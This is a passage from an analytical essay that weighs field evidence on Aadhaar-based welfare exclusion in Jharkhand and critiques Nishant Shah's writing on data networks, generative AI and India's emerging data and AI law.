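The second trial tested Aadhaar itself, in the ration shops of Jharkhand. The researchers randomised the order in which 132 sub-districts, with about 15 million beneficiaries, began to require authentication. In a version of the study circulated in 2020, they found that authentication alone did not reduce leakage. It slightly raised the average household's cost of collecting grain, and households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card received about 10 per cent less.

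Leakage did not fall, which makes sense given how dealers steal. A fingerprint check stops a dealer from inventing customers, but not from giving a real customer four kilos and writing down five, because her fingerprint proves only that she came to the shop.

In 2017 the state also began using the authentication records to work out how much grain each dealer should still have, and subtracted that amount from the next delivery. Leakage then fell sharply. But dealers who had already sold the missing grain could not make up the shortage, and some of it fell on their customers. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms.

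Drèze and his co-authors thought the economists had still been too kind to the system. *Balancing corruption and exclusion* calls the economists' summary of their findings misleading, and argues that a short-lived reduction in deliveries does not alter a diagnosis of "pain without gain". The two sides disagree less about the numbers than about what to count as an effect of Aadhaar. Authentication alone imposed costs and saved nothing. Savings came when officials used the data to discipline dealers, which would have been harder without authentication, but households also suffered further losses.

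Jharkhand had also been cancelling ration cards that it said belonged to "ghost" beneficiaries. The same economists sampled cards cancelled between 2016 and 2018 and looked for the households. Close to 88 per cent of the households were genuine, according to The Wire, so "ghost" was usually a false description. Some of the cancellations may still have been justified, because a real household can become ineligible.

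Together, the two trials are evidence against the idea that biometric welfare must exclude people. Much of the harm in Jharkhand came from decisions that officials could have made differently, such as reducing deliveries before they knew whether a dealer had any stock. In a later review of both studies, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar give governments five pieces of advice, the first of which is to build in safeguards. Failed scans, lost connections and empty shops are administrative faults that can be deadly, but their seriousness does not depend on Shah's distinction between identity and identification.

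### When the record overrules the person

Other findings relate more directly to Shah's claim because they describe cases in which the system worked as intended and the record counted for more than what the person said or anyone could see.

In October 2017 the pension of Premni Kunwar, a single woman in the village of Korta in Jharkhand, began going to someone else's account. By the end of November she had no grain left. Her ration dealer had none either, but he suggested that she authenticate anyway so that he could serve her first when the next stock came. Her fingerprint matched, but she died on 1 December before she received any food.

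Activists from the Right to Food Campaign investigated and concluded that she had starved. According to Narayanan and Ramesh, the UIDAI ruled out starvation because its records showed a successful authentication in late November and pension payments into an account. The diverted pension and the empty shop were administrative failures, but the UIDAI also treated a matching fingerprint as evidence that she had eaten, which supports Shah's argument.

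The job scheme offers a similar case on a far larger scale. In 2023 the government made an Aadhaar-based system compulsory for paying wages, so a worker's job card and bank account both had to be linked to her Aadhaar number. Officials had no clear instructions for names that did not match and, according to Narayanan and Ramesh, often deleted the worker. They put the deletions at more than 50 million within a year, an increase of 247 per cent. The article they cite dates from 2023, so many of the deletions probably came in the rush before the deadline. The government called the deletions routine and denied that the payment system had caused any.

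In unfinished research with two colleagues, Narayanan estimates that officials marked nearly two-thirds of deleted workers as "unwilling to work". If this is right, it is the closest match in the evidence to what Shah described. A worker should be the authority on whether she wants work, but an official replaced her answer with an option from a menu. The law does not allow deletion for unwillingness. Yet the government's website listed 12.6 million deleted job cards as "fake and duplicate" and counted them towards savings of about 155 billion rupees.

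A clerk could have written the same lie in a paper register, but the software offered the reason as a standard choice, and the totals then became evidence of the system's success.

Narayanan and Ramesh conclude more broadly that people who once claimed welfare as citizens with rights now receive it as "beneficiaries" who must keep verifying themselves against a database. One of their examples is Lalitha, a retired teacher in her eighties and the mother of one of the authors, who has to prove every year that she is alive to keep her pension. When her fingerprints failed at the bank, she spent a day and more than 700 rupees going from office to office, and asked the staff, "Is my presence not proof that I am alive?" She eventually got her certificate. The problem was mainly bad administration, because the bank could have accepted her presence as proof, as it had before 2015.

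The claim about citizenship is plausible, but nobody has measured it the way the economists measured grain. A good test would compare how people pursue their claims under paper and digital systems, since paper offices in rural India also humiliated many applicants. The article best documents a change in who has to correct errors. A woman can receive a maternity grant only if her details match in Aadhaar, at her bank and on an online portal. If a clerk has misspelt her name, she may have to travel to a distant centre late in pregnancy, more than once, to correct it.

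## Shah's 2022 essay and its bearing on automated decisions and AI

Shah's 2015 essay is about the records that institutions keep on people. *The Insidiousness of Information Overload*, Shah's part of the 2022 book with Rajadhyaksha and Hasan, also considers the information that software selects for those people to see. It hardly mentions Aadhaar and is about anyone who lives among data networks, so it is broader than the 2015 essay but also vaguer.

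Shah uses "information overload" to mean a permanent condition that network design produces, "not the bug but rather the feature", whereas the term usually means having too much to read. He grants that worry about too much information is ancient. Ecclesiastes complains that there is no end to the making of books, and in 1894 a Philadelphia editor reportedly warned readers that they might catch diseases by telephoning the sick. Shah thinks people have since stopped worrying and now take the excess for granted.

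Shah's essay opens with a case from July 2020, when a YouTuber, Shubham Mishra, filmed himself threatening the comedian Agrima Joshua with rape over a joke about a planned statue of the warrior king Shivaji. Viewers on both sides looked for a script or a plot behind the video, though the threat was plain. Shah concludes that people with too much information stop taking any of it at face value. A single case can't establish this, and people suspected plots long before YouTube.

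### The Simputer and the price of access

Shah distinguishes three ways people relate to information. They are subjects *of* information when they produce it about themselves, for example by posting. They are subject *to* information when advertising, propaganda or data mining shapes what they want and who they think they are. And they are subjective *to* information in that they filter it, keeping what is familiar or useful and ignoring the rest. People have always coped with too much information by filtering it, so someone who leaves the filtering to software saves work but also gives up a defence.

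Shah's best example of how this starts is the Simputer, a cheap computer that a group at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore proposed in 1998. It was to cost under 5,000 rupees and use speech and controls like those of a television remote, so that people who could not read English, or could not read at all, could use it. The designers expected a whole community to share one machine. A smart card would make the machine personal while the card's owner was logged in, and could combine a voter identity, electronic cash and other essential services in one profile.

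The system therefore had to have a profile of villagers before they could use it. Shah calls this the basic paradox of access, since users must let the network reach them before they can reach it. The Simputer never found a mass market, so it is evidence of how its designers thought, not of what such machines do to people. Any shared machine, like a lending library, also needs some way to tell its users apart. Putting votes and money into the same profile was a further choice that sharing a computer did not require.

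### The youser

Shah calls the person this process produces the "youser", from "you" and "user". He intends the word to replace the picture of a user who stands outside a network, picks it up for some purpose and puts it down again. Four shifts create the youser, though Shah gives headings to only two of them and covers the others in his discussion.

An illustration, which is not Shah's, may help. A widow applies for a state pension, and software decides whether she gets it.

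The shift from *representation to simulation*, a phrase Shah takes from the theorist Donna Haraway, is a change in what a record has to match. A passport photograph has to match a face. A network assembles a simulation from its own data, and Shah points out that the simulation's meaning can change when somebody adds new connections, even if nothing has changed in the person. Suppose the pension department links its list to the electricity company's. The widow's account shows heavy use because the house next door shares her meter, so her file now describes a comfortable household, although she is as poor as before.

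With the shift from *authority to authorization*, people stop relying on someone they have reason to believe and rely on one digital protocol to validate another. The village head confirms that the widow is poor, but the software accepts only an income certificate, and the office that issues certificates uses the electricity data too. The two databases match because one has copied the other. Shah's own example fits less well, because it shows people believing a rumour, with no protocol authorising anything. In 2018 a mob in Bidar district, in southern India, killed the software engineer Mohammad Azam after a companion of his offered chocolates to schoolchildren. WhatsApp videos had warned of kidnappers, and the mob trusted the videos over anything the men could say or show about who they were.

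*Possibility to probability* is harder to interpret, since Shah presents it as a tension between two ways of counting and puts the youser on both sides. He does clearly complain that software reduces everything that might happen to a probability, then uses that probability to shape what does happen. Suppose that four in five past applicants with bills like the widow's were ineligible, and the program refuses her even though she is eligible. If officials visit only the applicants it approves, nobody will discover the mistake, and her refusal will enter the data as another ineligible case.

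The last shift is from *memory to storage*. For Shah, memory includes the ability to forget, and even to remember wrongly on purpose, whereas storage only keeps things. When the two conflict, he writes, "you know that you are going to lose the battle". The widow remembers when her neighbours connected to the meter, but the company's file has no field for that, and the clerk believes the file. Storage can also help the weaker party. A pensioner with a stored record of past payments can disprove a clerk's claim that she never had any.

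### Between two algorithms

In the essay, Shah describes the human as "sandwiched" between two algorithms. One harvests data and builds a version of the person from it, and the other uses that version to decide what the person will see. The algorithms appear to confirm each other, because people's clicks depend on what they were shown and affect what they see next.

Shah's account fits a social media feed well. It fits welfare only in part, since a ration shop collects data but does not shape anyone's view of the world. The whole account would apply to the widow if, for example, a benefits website showed her only the schemes for which she seemed eligible. She would not apply for the others, and this would count as a sign that she did not need them. Shah gives no such case, so his account of the second algorithm is, for welfare, a warning about what officials might build.

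He expects two responses to such problems and distrusts both. One is more regulation. He thinks rules arrive after the harm is done. He also thinks governments write them for centralised media, while networks copy and spread material faster than any censor can act. Regulation can also give power to the companies it is meant to restrain. Shah cites an experiment in which the Centre for Internet and Society sent legally defective takedown notices to a small group of internet companies, and a large majority removed the material without scrutiny.

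The other response is to train users to cope. Shah objects that this treats the user as the fault in the system. It also asks people to check information by hand when there is already too much of it for that.

Shah's distrust of regulation is broader than his own evidence supports. In 2015 Facebook offered Indians free access to a selection of websites through a mobile operator. Campaigners gathered more than a million emails and comments against the plan, and in February 2016 the telecoms regulator prohibited that kind of pricing. Shah himself describes this as a victory for free and democratic access. The takedown rules failed because they made private companies the judges of other people's speech, but the pricing rule worked, banning a business practice outright before most Indians were online.

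### The mathematics

Shah supports the youser with claims from mathematics, logic and network science, and several are wrong.

Shah uses 0.999… to show that mathematics leaves room for endless possibility, saying that it approximates 1 but "never quite achieves it". In fact, 0.999… equals 1. Any finite string of 9s falls short of 1, but 0.999… is defined as the limit of the sequence 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, which is exactly 1. Algebra gives the same result: if x = 0.999…, then 10x = 9.999…, and subtracting x leaves 9x = 9, so x = 1. Shah also assigns probability to logic and possibility to mathematics, although probability theory is a branch of mathematics. He adds that an event that has happened once is likely to happen again, but a fair coin that has just landed heads still has only an even chance of landing heads again.

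Shah quotes the logician Maria Manzano as showing that neither first-order nor second-order logic has a "strongly complete" calculus, meaning a set of proof rules that can derive everything that follows from any given premises. This is wrong about first-order logic, which generalises about individual things. Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that it has such a calculus. Second-order logic, which also generalises about properties of things, lacks one on its standard reading. In second-order logic, read this way, one can write a sentence saying that only finitely many things exist, then add "there are at least two things", "there are at least three things", and so on without end. These sentences cannot all be true together, but any finite number of them can. Since a proof uses only finitely many premises, no proof can derive the contradiction.

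Even stated correctly, the result has little to do with pensions. A rule such as "refuse anyone with a large electricity bill" involves no advanced logic, and it is unfair to the widow because the bill is not all hers. In *Digitalisation, AI and Society*, the computer scientist Subhashis Banerjee (2024) uses similar vocabulary more effectively, calling an identity system sound if it never accepts the wrong person and complete if it never rejects the right one. Where a system can meet these standards only with some probability, he wants its designers to quantify the errors and analyse fully who might lose a service because of them. Shah's unease about probability calls for an analysis like this, which requires no theorem about what logic cannot prove.

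The most serious mistake concerns whether data refers to anything outside its network. Shah returns to his 2015 claim that a data network has no built-in relation to the world outside it, and now concludes that everything within one is "fake news". He relies partly on the physicist Albert-László Barabási's work on scale-free networks. In these, the share of nodes with *k* links falls roughly as *k* raised to a negative power, so most nodes have few links and a few hubs have very many. "Scale-free" means that no number of links is typical, which has no bearing on whether the nodes stand for anything. For example, citations between scientific papers form a network of roughly this shape, and its nodes stand for real papers that one can read.

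If Shah were right about reference, the widow would have no grounds for an appeal. She complains that the file is false because she did not use that electricity, but no entry could be false in a network whose entries referred to nothing.

The claims that survive are about how offices work. Officials can reclassify a person by joining two lists, accept one database as proof of another, act on an estimate in a way that hides its errors, and prefer a stored entry to the word of the person it describes. Anyone could test these claims by following a few hundred applications through a department. They also explain better than the metaphysics does why a wrong entry is so hard to correct.

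### What Shah has said about AI since

A February 2018 newspaper column by Shah ran under the line "Our intention and government action will determine our relationship with AI". Since 2022, he has written with less confidence about the government's role.

In *The unbearable oldness of generative artificial intelligence*, Shah (2024) applies his idea of the person between two algorithms to ChatGPT. People write the text that such a system learns from and read what it produces, but software does the interpreting in between. The human becomes "a data set to be harvested" and a writer of prompts. He argues that probability and verification overwrite causality and veracity, so a sentence passes because it is a likely continuation, whether or not it is true. He goes too far in saying that ChatGPT cannot express a lack of knowledge. Even then it sometimes replied that it did not know, and the real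 problem was that it also invented answers.

The same month, he published a column in The New Indian Express, *Protecting the individual from the AI* (2024). He rejects the idea that AI is too large for anyone to influence, and writes that the "I" must be "the measure of AI", not something that AI defines through its probabilities. This is hard to reconcile with the youser, because if networks have already remade the self, it is unclear which "I" should be the measure.

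In January 2025 Meta replaced its fact-checkers with notes written by users. In a column that month, listed by the Berkman Klein Center, Shah warned that the change undermined oversight, and he called for more accountability and governance of such companies. A year later he urged readers not to mistake the AI now available for the technology's natural state. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *In the new year, let us imagine new ways to approach AI* (2026), he attributes AI's present form to "extractive, profit-driven oligarchies" and thinks people could collectively imagine "other AIs".

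Shah's remark most directly relevant to automated decisions comes from an article about authorship. In a passage quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *What is a digital author?* (2026), he says that for generative AI "a missing data set is not a deterrent to the production of meaning", because the system predicts what the missing data might be from patterns elsewhere. An older program that found no income on the widow's form would have stopped, and somebody would have had to ask her. A predictive program can fill the blank with the income of households like hers. Statisticians have long filled gaps in surveys this way, and the errors may largely cancel out across a population, but they do not for a single applicant.

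On 1 May 2026, Shah wrote about Claude Mythos, a model that the AI company Anthropic had released only in limited preview. In the extract in The Indian Express' *Now, only damage control is possible* (2026), he argues that technologies are "propositions", not tools, and can be dangerous "in their very existence". He writes that Anthropic might hold back for a while, but others would build the same capacity and people would adapt to it. Another version of the column, The Indian Express' *Message from Claude Mythos* (2026), describes a digital commons that once depended on the people who built it, the publics who used it and the governments that regulated it. He says large language models have destabilised all three.

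One headline on the column says it is too late for regulation, but newspaper editors usually write the headlines, and Shah's own complaint is narrower. The Berkman Klein Center's *Message from Claude Mythos* (2026) says AI companies have made regulation "the last line of redress", although its proper job was to prevent the harm. In the 2022 essay, Shah likewise faulted most interventions for recognising problems only after the fact. Together, the texts suggest that he objects to late regulation more than to regulation itself, though that is an inference. The January and May columns are harder to reconcile, because if any capacity that exists is bound to become normal, people have less room to choose other AIs.

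### What Indian law offers the applicant

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act dates from 2023 but takes full effect only on 13 May 2027, as the privacy executive Shivangi Nadkarni (2026) notes in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. Under the Act as parliament passed it, people can ask for a summary of the data an organisation holds on them, have errors corrected and file complaints. An organisation likely to use personal data for a decision about someone must also ensure that the data are complete, accurate and consistent, a duty directly relevant to the widow's case.

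The rest of the Act helps the widow less. It contains no general right to an explanation of an automated decision or to human review of one. The rights to see and correct data apply where a person has consented to its use, but the state may use certain existing records to provide benefits without asking again. It is therefore doubtful that she could make the pension department correct the data it took from the electricity company. A few months after the Act passed, Banerjee reported considerable doubts about its scope and structure.

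The government's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 list accountability and understandable design among their principles, but they rely on existing laws and voluntary measures and give applicants no new enforceable rights. In June 2026 the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that India needed a law specific to AI, which Nadkarni reads as a departure from the government's earlier position.

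Meanwhile, the binding rules address other problems. Amendments to the Information Technology Rules regulate AI-generated content through platform liability, and Law School Policy Review (2026) questions whether that framework is the right way to regulate AI. In June 2026, the central bank published draft guidance on how lenders should manage the risks of their models, including AI systems bought from outside. The guidance might help lenders catch a faulty credit model before it refuses anyone, the kind of early check Shah says is missing, but it covers finance and not pensions.

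The courts have insisted most strongly on human responsibility. On 2 July 2026 the Supreme Court set aside two tribunals' orders because they relied on precedents that AI had invented, and told the Bar Council to appoint a committee on rules for lawyers who file such citations. Nadkarni calls the ruling the clearest Indian statement yet that a human must remain in the loop. The ruling came only after an appeal to the Supreme Court, and few people who are refused a pension could take their case that far.

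Shah does not assess the Act or the guidelines in these texts, so what he would say about them is an inference. He would probably object that the Act is written for a person who knows what data exist about her, notices the error and has time to pursue it, the well-trained user he distrusts. He might add that correcting one record does not fix the links between records, which caused the harm. Both objections have merit. But the 2022 essay offers the widow only "resistance, critique, and collectivity", and she still needs to claim her pension. It would help her more if the department had to tell her which record it had used, and if an official had the power to visit the house, look at the meter and overrule the software.
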